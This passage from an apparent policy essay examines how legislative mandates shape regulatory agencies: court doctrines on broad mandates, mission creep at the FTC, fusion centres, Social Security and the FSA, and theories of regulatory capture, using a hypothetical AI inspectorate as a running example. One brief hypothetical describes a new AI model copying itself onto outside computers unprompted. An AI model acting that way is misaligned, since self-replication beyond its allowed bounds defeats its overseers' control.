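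The list of pollutants has hardly changed since. EPA removed caprolactam, used to make nylon, in 1996 and the solvent methyl ethyl ketone in 2005. Its first addition, in January 2022, was 1-bromopropane, a solvent used in degreasing and dry cleaning. A trade group for makers of competing solvents had petitioned for the listing in October 2010, and New York State followed a year later. The law gave EPA 18 months to answer a petition, but EPA took more than nine years to grant this one and another year and a half to list the chemical.

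The AI inspectorate could face the same delay under Mandate C. The 1990 law set a procedure and a deadline for adding hazards, but no penalty for missing it like the one that applied to late industry standards. A legislature could provide, for example, that a proposed hazard goes on the list automatically unless the inspectorate rejects it in time and gives reasons.

### How courts read broad mandates

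From 1984 to 2024, American judges followed a doctrine named after the *Chevron* case, under which they accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means.

Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, for instance by using a word like "appropriate". The judge must then decide the limits of that choice and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. A phrase such as "in the judgment of the Administrator" would still give EPA some discretion. But an agency can no longer expect to win a close argument about what its mandate covers, so ambiguity is now riskier for agencies.

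Courts apply a further test, called the major questions doctrine, to large agency decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the EPA had relied on a provision about the "best system of emission reduction" to set limits that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of such economic and political significance.

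Supporters of the major questions doctrine argue that Congress doesn't usually hide enormous powers in vague or minor provisions, and that elected legislators should make the largest choices, as Lowi and Tucker also want. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that Congress uses broad language so that agencies can deal with problems it can't foresee. Critics also complain that nobody knows in advance which questions are major. The doctrine would give a court a further reason to stop the AI inspectorate from halting all new releases under mandate A.

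The Court has been far less willing to strike down broad mandates altogether. It has done so only twice because Congress delegated too much, both times in 1935. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that telecommunications companies pay into and that subsidizes phone and internet service. The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical limit on what the FCC could collect. The Court held, six to three, that the law gave enough guidance by requiring "sufficient" funding and describing the services and people to be supported. A broad mandate is therefore likely to survive in court, but judges may read it as allowing less than its words suggest.

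The European Union started from a stricter rule. In *Meroni* (1958), its Court of Justice held that European institutions could delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not wide discretion over policy. The United Kingdom relied on this rule when it challenged a law that let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The court upheld the law in 2014 because it set precise conditions for using the power, even though nobody could list the possible emergencies beforehand. The authority could act only if there was a threat to financial markets or stability and national regulators hadn't dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult other bodies first, and each ban expired after three months unless renewed.

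### Who can dismiss an agency's leaders

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from the president by putting a commission in charge and allowing the president to dismiss its members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission, overruling the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies to carry out its mandate, and that the president must be able to control anyone who uses that power.

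Dozens of commissions have similar protections, and the president can now probably dismiss their members without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook* because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should get an exception. The Court also left open whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint.

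The ruling removes a protection against dismissal that may have mattered a good deal to Congress. In the survey by Clinton and colleagues, executives at independent commissions put the balance of influence 0.78 points closer to Congress than executives elsewhere did. That is more than three times the effect of a one-step change in the number of committees. Nobody knows how much of the difference came from the dismissal rules, because commissions also have several members and often a required balance between the parties.

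A president who can dismiss commissioners still can't repeal their statutory duties. If a law orders a commission to issue a standard by a certain date, outsiders may be able to get a court to enforce that duty, whoever runs the commission. A general duty gives outsiders much less to enforce and leaves most of the choices to commissioners who can lose their jobs for displeasing the president. After *Slaughter*, a Congress that distrusts the president therefore has more reason to write an enumerated mandate.

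Changing existing broad mandates will be harder. Both the dissent and Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence suggested that Congress might never have given commissions so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. But Gorsuch expected presidents to veto any law that reduced this power, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to pass it.

The Congressional Research Service lists some other options. Congress could forbid a commission to act without a minimum number of members, which would let the Senate stop the commission's work by refusing to confirm nominees. It could also require a supermajority of commissioners for each decision, so that the president's party would need a vote from the other party. Both rules would restrain a commission that exceeded its mandate, but they could also prevent one from carrying out its listed duties.

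## When agencies outgrow or neglect their mandates

Courts and legislators can restrain an agency that exceeds its mandate only if they can tell that it has done so. This can be difficult because critics apply the term "mission creep" to almost any growth in an agency's work, including growth that a legislature ordered. An agency can also fail by neglecting a task that the law plainly gave it.

### Three kinds of growth

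Suppose the hypothetical AI inspectorate has mandate B, which requires it to test new models for cyber, biological and chemical misuse. Its director starts testing whether models can write convincing fake product reviews and argues that this counts as cyber misuse. This is mission creep in the strict sense, because the agency has stretched the words of its mandate.

Now suppose parliament amends the law so that the inspectorate must also check hiring software for discrimination. The inspectorate would be breaking the law if it refused, though newspapers might call the new checks mission creep too.

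Or suppose inspectors find that a new model copies itself onto outside computers without anyone telling it to. Nobody has misused the model, so mandate B may not cover the problem. The inspectors investigate anyway and tell parliament the same week. They may have exceeded their authority, but most people would want them to respond to a new hazard like this.

Three questions help tell such cases apart: who authorized the change, whether resources followed, and whether the original task suffered. If the legislature authorized the new work, it isn't mission creep, even if the decision was foolish. If the agency acted alone, continued funding suggests that legislators accept the work, since they are unlikely to keep paying for something they know about and reject. Damage to the original task matters in either case, because even a lawful new duty can keep an agency from doing its original job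 well.

These questions don't settle every case. In a real emergency, an agency may wait months for money and have to drop other work in the meantime. It then also matters whether the hazard was really new and whether the agency was open about what it was doing.

### Why agencies expand, or refuse to

William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) assumes that officials want larger budgets, which bring them status, promotions and staff. Officials also know what their work costs, while legislators know only what it seems to be worth. Suppose a year's first inspection is worth 10 to the public, the second 9, the third 8 and so on, and each costs 6. The legislature should fund only five, because the sixth is worth 5. But nine inspections are worth 54 and cost 54, so an agency that can make the legislature choose between nine and none can get a budget for all nine, leaving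 the public with no net benefit.

This theory concerns agencies doing too much of the same thing. It extends to mission creep if agencies take on new tasks to justify larger budgets, but it does not easily explain why agencies refuse tasks that come with money.

Wilson argues that officials value autonomy more than size. They want a job that is clearly theirs, so they avoid work that another agency also claims or that would bring new critics. But they may take on a task to keep a rival from getting it. J. Edgar Hoover's refusal to let the FBI enforce narcotics laws fits this explanation better than Niskanen's.

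Daniel Carpenter, who later co-edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argues that an agency with a reputation for expertise among many different groups can persuade politicians to give it the powers it wants. Carrigan and Poole retell his example of Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the U.S. Department of Agriculture. Wiley produced evidence that additives in food and medicine were harmful and built a movement around it, which led to the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. Congress authorized the new work, so it wasn't mission creep, but Wiley had spent years persuading Congress to do so.

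Agencies may also expand because voters, journalists and politicians often bring new problems to existing agencies. Tirole, discussing green central banks, wonders whether such agencies are building empires, trying to appear responsible to avoid political interference, or making up for governments' failures, but he doesn't claim to know.

The explanations predict different responses to a new task that comes with no extra money. Officials who want a larger budget would refuse it. Officials who care about autonomy would accept it if a rival would otherwise get it, and those who care about reputation would accept it if doing it well would impress people who matter to them. If outside demand drives expansion, officials will take on the task when the pressure is strong enough, whatever they want themselves. Real officials can have several of these motives at once, so a single case rarely rules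 out any of the explanations.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the word "unfair"

In 1938 Congress prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in business and left the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to work out what "unfair" meant. In 1964 the commission said it would consider whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury. It rarely used this test until 1972, when the Supreme Court cited it with apparent approval. According to Howard Beales, a former head of the commission's consumer protection bureau, the commission then claimed that any one of these grounds was enough. On that reading, it could condemn a practice as immoral without showing that the practice hurt anyone or considering whether it helped consumers.

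Congress confirmed in 1975 that the Federal Trade Commission could issue general rules. The commission then proposed nearly one rule a month, which Beales and Muris (2017) call a "binge" in *The Obama FTC departed from its predecessors to the detriment of consumers*. One proposal would have limited advertisers of over-the-counter drugs to the exact terms that the Food and Drug Administration required on labels. The commission hadn't asked whether other words harmed consumers or whether some might be clearer. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, suggested that it could also use its power over unfair practices against polluters and tax cheats.

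The commission's most troublesome proposal came in 1978, when it considered banning television advertising to young children and advertisements for sugary foods to somewhat older ones. The *Washington Post* called the commission the "National Nanny". In 1980, Congress briefly let the commission's funding lapse and barred new rules that restricted advertising on the ground of unfairness. The law firm Collier Shannon Scott calls the congressional ban on reviving the children's proposal "a rare rebuke for a regulatory agency".

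In December 1980 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a stricter definition of an unfair practice. Under it, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Congress wrote this definition into law in 1994 and added a further limit on appeals to public policy.

The definition made the commission's mandate less vague without limiting it to a list of products or industries, so the commission could still deal with new problems. It found that International Harvester had acted unfairly by not warning farmers that fuel could spurt from its tractors and explode. Accidents were very rare, but the injuries were serious, a warning would have cost little, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger. The commission also ruled against Orkin, a pest-control company that had raised the fixed annual fee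 in 207,000 lifetime contracts. Each customer lost only about $7 a year, but the company took in more than $7.5 million.

For a few years after 1994, however, the commission hardly used the power. Beales complains that it sometimes twisted the law on deception to reach conduct that was harmful but not deceptive. Being punished for overreach may have made officials too cautious, even under a definition they had written themselves.

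The legal scholar Luke Herrine rejects most of this history in *The Folklore of Unfairness* (2021). He argues that the rules of the 1970s were popular and that the businesses whose profits they threatened organized the backlash. In his view, the new definition mattered less than the economists and lawyers who took over the commission in the 1980s and didn't want to use its powers. Neither he nor Beales is neutral, since Herrine wants a broader standard and Beales defends the narrower one he helped to apply. The rules' popularity doesn't prove that the commission had the authority it claimed. But Congress had strengthened its rulemaking power only five years before the rebuke, so officials weren't acting entirely on their own when they expanded its reach.

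A later dispute suggests that definitions have some effect. In November 2022 the commission announced a wider reading of "unfair methods of competition", an older phrase that the 1994 definition doesn't cover. ITIF's *How to Restore Limiting Principles for "Unfair Methods of Competition" in Antitrust* (2023) criticizes this as an attempt to radically reshape antitrust law and proposes one standard of fairness for both phrases. *Regulating Beyond the Rule of Reason*, a law review article, objects that the commission planned a series of rules to make markets "fair and equitable". The commission chose to expand through the phrase Congress left undefined, and in 2024 a federal court struck down the best-known result, a ban on agreements that stop employees from joining competitors.

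### Fusion centers

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, U.S. states set up fusion centers, offices where local police and federal agencies could share information about terrorism. The centers had a much narrower purpose than the FTC, but many soon adopted an "all crimes, all hazards" approach, which could include anything from car theft to hurricanes. Local police rarely encounter terrorists, so a center that dealt only with terrorism had little to offer the agencies it depended on for staff and information. Supporters also argued that ordinary crimes such as fraud can fund terrorist attacks.

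In October 2012 a U.S. Senate subcommittee published the results of a two-year investigation. It had examined 13 months of draft intelligence reports that Department of Homeland Security officers filed from fusion centers. Of 574 unclassified drafts, the department canceled 188, often because they contained nothing useful or risked violating people's civil liberties. Of the 386 it published, only 94 had a connection to terrorism. The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. The department couldn't say how much federal money had gone to the centers since 2003, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

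Dansky (2012) of the American Civil Liberties Union reported that the subcommittee's parent committee soon published a statement denouncing the findings and crediting the centers with a significant role in many recent terrorism cases. The low number of terrorism reports is also hard to interpret, because plots are rare and even an excellent center might find none in 13 months. The poor quality of the drafts is better evidence of failure, but bad training could have caused it as easily as too many tasks.

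It is also unclear whose mandate the centers outgrew. A blog post, emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer the Most Basic Question* (2012), points out that the investigators judged the centers only on counterterrorism. States owned and ran the centers, and could reasonably want help with crimes such as burglary. When Congress formally authorized federal support in 2007, its definition of a fusion center covered criminal as well as terrorist activity. One official told the investigators that federal access to state and local information wasn't a principal reason to support the centers but had been "a selling point to the Feds". The federal government may have paid for a counterterrorism program while the states were building centers with a broader purpose.

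### Disability claims at the Social Security Administration

The Social Security Administration's expansion is easier to classify, because Congress ordered it. Pensions had suited the agency well because clerks could check a worker's age and earnings record and would usually reach the same answer. In 1956 Congress added cash benefits for people too disabled to work, which required judging how badly a back injury or a mental illness limited each applicant. State agencies made most of the first decisions under federal rules, dividing the responsibility further.

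In 1980 Congress ordered regular reviews of people receiving disability benefits, and the Reagan administration sped them up. Over the next few years, the agency told nearly half a million people that their benefits would end, and about 200,000 of them won the benefits back on appeal. Some states refused to carry out the reviews. In 1984 Congress generally required the agency to show that a person's condition had improved before stopping payments.

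Carrigan and Poole, citing Martha Derthick's 1990 study, conclude that the disability work did major damage to the agency's culture. The agency continued to pay pensions. The damage came from the type of task as well as the number of tasks, since another benefit based on age and earnings would have required little new judgment. Niskanen's theory explains little here, because the demand for the work came from Congress. A more precise mandate could not have prevented the expansion either, since Congress wrote the mandate and was adding to it.

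### Neglect before the financial crisis

*Political pressures, organizational identity, and attention to tasks* (Gilad, 2015) compares Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) with Israel's bank supervisor in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Both had to keep banks safe by checking that the banks had enough capital to absorb losses and enough cash to pay what they owed. Both also had to protect customers from unfair treatment. The Israeli supervisor still had both duties in 2013, according to the Bank of Israel's *Activities of the Banking Supervision Department*, which describes them as closely related.

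Politicians and journalists pressed both regulators to do more about the treatment of customers. The Israeli supervisor, which saw itself mainly as a guardian of bank safety, resisted. The FSA wanted to be a world leader in regulation and was not strongly attached to either task. It put substantial resources into an experimental program on treating customers fairly and gave less attention to capital and cash. According to Carrigan and Poole's summary of the research, this left Britain more exposed to the crisis than Israel.

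The British government had to rescue the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in 2008. The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) partly confirms Gilad's account. MoneyWeek's *FSA sees mix of factors behind the failure of RBS* quotes the FSA's admission that it "was too focused on conduct regulation" and that its supervision of major banks' safety was inadequate. But the report also blamed the bank's managers, mistaken beliefs about the stability of the financial system, and political pressure for a "light touch". BBC's *Abdication at the Royal Bank* notes that the FSA also had to work within international capital rules that turned out to be dangerously weak. The FSA might therefore have missed the danger even if it had not focused on conduct.

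Gilad presents the comparison as an illustration of a theory. The two countries have very different banks, so the comparison can't show how much the regulators' identities mattered. But the two agencies responded differently to similar pressure, so outside demand doesn't fully explain their responses.

The wording of the FSA's founding statute may also have contributed. It set four objectives: market confidence, public awareness, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. It didn't mention the soundness of banks, which officials had to infer from the other goals. Parliament added financial stability as an objective in 2010. The government then decided to split the FSA into a Prudential Regulation Authority for the safety of banks and a Financial Conduct Authority for their treatment of customers, as HR Magazine's *FSA report blames culture of poor decisions for failure of RBS*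 reported.

Concentrating on one task sometimes works. During the U.S. savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s and early 1990s, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation prioritized the solvency of its insurance fund, and Carrigan and Poole attribute much of its effective response to that choice. The FSA's leaders also set priorities, but they neglected the task that mattered most in 2008.

### Whether lists prevent mission creep

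The table applies the three questions to the four cases.

| Case | Mandate | Who authorized the change | Did resources follow? | Did the original task suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Vague standard | Mainly the commission, encouraged by a court opinion and a 1975 law | Congress cut off money for several days | Not the main complaint |
| Fusion centers | Narrow purpose at first | States, then Congress in 2007 | Yes, though nobody knew how much | Probably, but terrorism is rare |
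| Social Security | Precise, with tasks added later | Congress | Yes for benefits, less clearly for staff | Pensions continued, but the agency's culture suffered |
| FSA | Several unranked objectives | No new authority needed | The agency moved resources between tasks | Yes, by the agency's own account |

Only the FTC comes close to mission creep in the strict sense, and Herrine would dispute even that. Its case is some evidence that agencies stretch vague mandates. But the fusion centers expanded despite having a narrow purpose, perhaps because that purpose came from a shared understanding after the 2001 attacks rather than a statutory list that somebody would have had to amend. They are therefore a poor test of enumerated mandates. Investigators and scholars also chose these agencies because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often agencies with each kind of mandate stay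 within it.

No well-known systematic study shows that agencies with enumerated mandates are less prone to mission creep than agencies with broad ones. The large studies by Chun and Rainey and by Carrigan measured how well agencies performed, not whether they took on unauthorized work.

Comparing mission creep under broad and enumerated mandates is difficult because a list makes mission creep easier to see. Suppose two agencies each begin ten new activities in a decade. One has an enumerated mandate, and all ten activities are clearly outside it. The other has a broad duty to protect the public, and critics can show that only two of its activities exceed that duty. A researcher who counted violations would conclude that the list had made mission creep five times worse, even though both agencies had added the same number of activities. It would be fairer to record every new activity, authorized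 or not, and then find out who approved it, who paid for it and what the agency stopped doing in order to take it on.

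## Whether a broad mandate makes capture more or less likely

An agency can stay within its mandate, carry out every task on its list, and still do the work the way the industry prefers. Supporters of broad mandates think this kind of regulatory capture is less likely when an agency deals with many industries, because no single one can dominate it. Critics answer that loose wording makes favors easier to hide. Some economists favor dividing powers over an industry among several agencies, so that a company has to win over more than one.

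### How an industry gains influence

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and benefit most from it. His explanation starts from unequal stakes. Suppose a rule would cost 100 million customers $1 a year each and earn five companies $20 million a year each. Each company could profitably spend millions lobbying for the rule, but a customer who spent an afternoon opposing it would give up time worth more than $1. Customers are also hard to organize, because those who do nothing still save the dollar if others defeat the rule. Engstrom (2013) calls this the classic account of capture, in which some interests systematically win because they can organize more easily. There are exceptions, such as the National Rifle Association, which Bagley (2010) mentions in *Protecting the Public Interest* as a powerful group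 with a large and scattered membership.

Career moves between an agency and its industry, often called the revolving door, are another source of influence. Career concerns make officials work hard, but they can also make officials lenient toward a regulated company they hope to join. Officials who come from the industry may share its views and have friends there. Former officials who join a company know whom to call at the agency and which arguments will work.

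Agencies also need information that only companies have, and companies can present it selectively. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, built a model in which companies gain from their expertise because the subject is too complex for the agency to master cheaply, and in which a legislature may prefer an agency that sympathizes with the companies. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach doubts two of the model's assumptions, that an agency could always learn a rule's effects if it spent enough and that companies fully understand the harm they cause. Because agencies need companies' information, close contact with industry isn't always a bad sign. In *The Benefits of Capture*, Reiss (2012) objects that the word "capture" stigmatizes such relationships and hides their possible benefits.

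Officials may come to see problems as the industry does, without any bribe or job offer. James Kwak calls this cultural capture. He thinks officials start to identify with the people they regulate, defer to high-status executives, and avoid conflict with people they meet often. The idea dates back at least to 1892, when the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it got older. Scholars often quote his letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one interested observer expected.

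Industries can also pressure an agency through legislators. In early versions of capture theory, companies gave money and support to the members of the subcommittee that oversaw their regulator, and those members told the agency what to do. The rest of Congress paid little attention. Bagley (2010) observes in *Agency Hygiene* that companies can also persuade legislators to cut an agency's budget, which can defeat even diligent officials.

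But legislators respond to voters too. Weingast (1978) argued in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* that an agency serves the public as long as enough people vote on the issue it deals with. When they lose interest, the industry becomes the only group rewarding politicians, and the agency starts to favour it. A new public movement can reverse this, so on this theory capture need not be permanent.

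### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to show three things. The accuser has to define what the public interest required, specifically enough that the definition could be proved wrong. Policy must have shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. And the industry must have acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. It isn't enough that the industry benefited or had a motive.

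Stigler used a much looser standard. He thought researchers could work out a regulation's real purpose from who gained and who lost. The economist Roger Noll warned that almost any regulation redistributes income, so researchers who look for winners will nearly always find some.

A 1927 decision about radio shows how the looser standard can mislead. The Federal Radio Commission chose not to expand the range of frequencies available for broadcasting, and later writers treated this as a favor to existing stations, which would face fewer competitors. But David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the record and found that radio engineers, manufacturers and amateurs had all opposed expansion for their own reasons. Broadcasters were divided, and some were among the strongest supporters of expansion.

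The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the U.S. airline business until Congress abolished it, probably comes closest to meeting all three requirements. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find the proof of the industry's part in the policy incomplete. Wallach considers their definition exceptionally demanding and complains that some contributors to their own book don't meet it. He thinks people often accuse an agency of capture to avoid explaining why its policy is bad for the public.

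Bagley discusses the agency responsible for the safety of U.S. oil and gas pipelines, which was criticized after a deadly pipeline explosion in California in 2010. The industry was well organized and few members of the public had heard of the agency, so capture was possible. But the agency might also have lacked legal authority, money or competent staff. Or perhaps it was doing its job, and the country tolerated occasional explosions because preventing all of them would cost too much. Even a lack of money would not rule out capture, since the industry might have lobbied Congress to keep the budget small.

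Politics can produce the same results as capture. Many observers thought the EPA favored industry in the 1980s, but President Reagan had openly wanted lighter regulation. If voters elect a president who promises fewer rules, an agency that writes fewer rules may be following its political leaders, regardless of industry pressure.

A precise mandate makes capture somewhat easier to prove, because critics can compare the agency's conduct with a specific instruction. But the instruction may not be a good measure of the public interest, since the industry may have influenced the legislators who wrote it.

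### One industry or many

In 1992 the legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued that legislators can influence which interests dominate an agency by deciding whether it covers one industry or several. An agency that deals with a single industry hears mostly from that industry, and its own importance may depend on the industry's success. Richard Revesz had argued for similar reasons in 1990 that large agencies with general responsibilities are less vulnerable to capture. Bagley thinks it would be extremely difficult for any one industry to capture the EPA.

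Covering many industries could weaken several of the sources of influence. Suppose an official who offends an industry loses any chance of a job there. At a single-industry regulator, she may lose every private employer who values her knowledge, but at an agency that deals equally with ten industries, she may lose only a tenth of them. Officials at the broader agency will also hear from people with different outlooks, and may be able to check one industry's claims against another's.

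Industries may also oppose favors to each other. If an agency must cut total emissions by 100 tons and excuses power plants from 30 of them, other industries have to cut those 30 tons instead. They have a reason to object and, unlike most members of the public, the money to do it well.

These advantages depend on how the agency organizes its work. If the official spends 20 years inspecting only power plants, her contacts and job prospects will be much like those of an official at a power-plant agency. The legal scholar Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010) examines other features that can protect an agency from one-sided pressure, including funding that doesn't depend on the legislature and limits on moves between the agency and industry. A legislature could adopt either one without changing how many industries the agency covers.

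Bagley's history of capture theory offers some support for multi-industry agencies. The original examples of capture were the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which protected transport companies from new competitors. During the 1970s and 1980s, Congress removed much of this kind of regulation. It also passed economy-wide health and safety laws, such as the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments and the workplace safety law of the same year. It was hard to believe that industries had obtained these laws for their own benefit, since many companies wanted less of the resulting regulation.

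Scholars therefore changed the theory. They stopped assuming that an industry would use a friendly subcommittee to obtain rules against its competitors, and studied how companies influence officials directly and whether this weakens rules or enforcement. Carpenter and Moss call this weakening "corrosive capture". Judge Richard Posner, a contributor to their book, wondered whether it differed enough from the original idea that scholars should stop using the word "capture".

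The history doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, because the newer agencies also had a different job. The Civil Aeronautics Board could decide which airlines flew a route and what they charged, so capturing it could make an airline richer. A company that captures a safety regulator can usually gain only lower costs. If Congress had given one agency power over prices and entry in ten industries, all ten might have tried to use it against their competitors.

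The history of the Interstate Commerce Commission suggests that an agency can be captured even when it regulates rival industries. The commission regulated railroads from 1887 and trucking companies from 1935. The two industries competed for freight, but Bagley names both among those that agencies like it consistently protected. An agency can satisfy rivals by limiting competition for all of them, while customers pay higher prices.

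Adding industries to an agency's mandate may do even less to prevent corrosive capture, a general weakening of the rules, than to prevent favors for one industry. Carpenter and Moss suggest that companies find it easier to agree on weaker regulation than on barriers to entry, because weaker regulation can lower costs for all of them, while barriers help some and hurt others. A steelmaker and a paper mill may disagree about which of them should cut emissions, but both would welcome fewer inspections.

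An agency also needs enough money to withstand industry pressure. The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates makers of toys, furniture, power tools and thousands of other products, yet Bagley says it is widely understood to be captured. He says industry can easily dominate agencies with few resources and little political support, and that this commission has long been short of staff. Its broad coverage may have made the shortage worse by spreading a small staff over more companies.

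Direct comparisons of single-industry and multi-industry regulators are scarce. Weingast examined the budgets of the regulators of consumer products, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. He reasoned that serving a scattered public costs an agency more than serving an organized industry, so Congress's budget decisions should show whom it wanted the agency to serve. His theory was that agencies move towards and away from industry as public interest changes. It fitted every case except food and drugs, which no theory explained well.

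The nuclear power regulator oversaw a single industry, while the consumer product, workplace and trade regulators covered large parts of the economy. The same theory fitted both kinds of regulator, which suggests that public attention may matter more than breadth. But Weingast called his results tentative, and he wasn't trying to measure the effect of breadth. Budgets are also indirect evidence, since Congress may raise an agency's budget for many reasons.

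### Loose wording and conflicting duties

In 1975 Donald Baker, a senior official in the U.S. Justice Department, told a Senate subcommittee that the trouble with the Civil Aeronautics Board was its discretion and the way the board used it. He thought regulators generally received broad discretion, came under the influence of the companies they regulated, and used that discretion in those companies' favor.

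Suppose a law tells an agency to keep a chemical in drinking water at an "acceptable" level. An official who wants to help a water company can accept 50 units where a stricter official would accept 10, and each can defend the choice. If the law sets the limit at 10, accepting 50 is a visible violation. The official could still help the company by testing the water less often or delaying a fine, so a precise limit doesn't remove every opportunity for favoritism.

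This is an argument against vague mandates rather than broad ones. The Civil Aeronautics Board covered one industry and had wide discretion over it, so neither a clear rule nor many competing lobbies protected it from capture. A multi-industry agency with numerical limits would have both protections.

A precise law can also favor a particular industry or occupation. Two of Stigler's main examples of capture were state limits on the weight of trucks and state licensing of occupations, and legislatures, rather than agencies, made most of these rules. A weight limit in pounds is very precise, but it could still protect railroads from competition. Precision makes it harder for officials to depart from the law, which helps the public only if the law is good.

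Bagley also warns that an agency with conflicting duties is more prone to capture. When an agency must favor one duty over another, pressure from industry can settle the choice. He gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, which leased the seabed and regulated drilling on it. He is less worried about agencies like the EPA, which regulates much of the economy but whose many duties mostly don't conflict.

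### Dividing the powers over one industry

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort developed a different defense against capture in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). A regulator who learns facts about a company that the legislature can't see might hide them in exchange for a bribe or some other benefit. Laffont and Martimort argued that a legislature can make such deals harder by dividing the job among several regulators, so that none of them knows everything.

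Suppose a shipping company would gain $10 million if two facts about its costs stayed hidden, but $2 million if only one did. If a single official knows both facts, the company would pay up to $10 million for the official's silence. The legislature could prevent the deal by rewarding the official for reporting the facts, but the reward would have to be more than $10 million.

Now suppose two officials know one fact each, and each expects the other to report. One official's silence is then worth only $2 million to the company. The legislature can prevent the company from buying either official's silence by offering each a reward of slightly more than $2 million, or a little over $4 million in total. This simplified example leaves out much of the original theory, but it shows how separation can make honesty cheaper to reward.

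The saving disappears if the company can arrange both deals together. It could then offer the officials up to $10 million between them, so the rewards would again have to total more than $10 million. Separation therefore works best when regulators can't easily make a joint deal with the company. But some of the cooperation that makes such a deal easier also helps honest regulators do their jobs. Lee (2019) argues that giving each agency one core mission can be a poor choice when it creates conflicts between agencies or makes them duplicate work. A legislature has to weigh those problems against the protection from capture.

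Marín Uribe and Sicotte (2003), in *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?*, tested the theory on a reorganization of U.S. maritime regulation that divided one agency's duties between two agencies. If the single agency had been helping shipping companies at the public's expense, and separation made this harder, investors should have expected the companies' profits to fall.

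Researchers usually measure such expectations with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved on the day of the news if nothing unusual had happened, and compare this with what the shares did:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

For example, suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market rises 1% on the day the government announces a reorganization, the expected return is 1.2%. If the company's shares fall 2% instead, the abnormal return is −3.2%. One company's shares may fall for many reasons, so researchers look for a pattern across companies and across the days when investors learned something new.

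Marín Uribe and Sicotte found strong evidence that investors considered the split bad for ocean carriers, as Laffont and Martimort's theory predicts. They also found some evidence that net-exporting industries benefited. Exporters pay to ship goods, so this fits the idea that the old agency had been helping carriers at their customers' expense.

Share prices are useful here because investors lose money when they guess wrong, and because prices respond long before anyone can measure an agency's performance. But they reflect investors' expectations, which may have been mistaken. Investors may also have been responding to something else about the reorganization, such as a sign that the government intended to be stricter with carriers. A loss for carriers also doesn't prove that the public benefited. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the study is evidence that the structure of regulation affected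 the industry's prospects, but it doesn't establish what the carriers had done to influence the old agency.

The study is also of little help in deciding whether an agency should cover one industry or many. A legislature can follow both Laffont and Martimort's theory, which concerns how many regulators a company faces, and Macey's argument, which concerns how many industries a regulator covers. A U.S. chemical plant, for example, answers to one agency for emissions and another for worker safety, and each agency also regulates most other industries.

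### Industry fees and the choice of regulator

Industry fees are often blamed for capture, though Carrigan and Poole found little systematic evidence that they cause it. In the best-known American example, from before the 2008 financial crisis, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Office of Thrift Supervision both depended on payments from the banks and savings institutions they supervised. These institutions could also choose their regulator by choosing between several kinds of federal and state charter. Bagley argues that this gave the agencies a strong reason to regulate lightly to attract institutions, because an agency that lost them would lose its income.

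If a bank had to pay the same regulator whatever it did, it couldn't threaten to take its money elsewhere. Congress could have removed the threat either by funding both agencies from taxes, as Bagley recommends, or by making one agency responsible for all the institutions. The second remedy favors a broader mandate. Dividing an industry between regulators can be dangerous when companies can choose their regulator, as banks could. Under Laffont and Martimort's separation, a company must instead answer to several regulators at once.

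Capture theory is hard to apply to banking. Baxter points out that several regulators with different missions oversee banks, so they may not be equally vulnerable to capture. A finding that one of them was captured wouldn't prove that the whole system was.

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration charges drug companies fees to review their products. Daniel Carpenter believes these fees have let the industry influence how people discuss drug regulation and have contributed to hurried reviews. However, he doesn't think the agency protects established companies from competitors in the way Stigler described.

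### More industries or more hazards

A broad mandate can cover many industries or many of the hazards that one industry creates, and much of the disagreement about broad mandates and capture comes from treating these as the same. Adding industries spreads the lobbying among groups that may want different things, while adding hazards within one industry leaves the agency dealing with the same companies.

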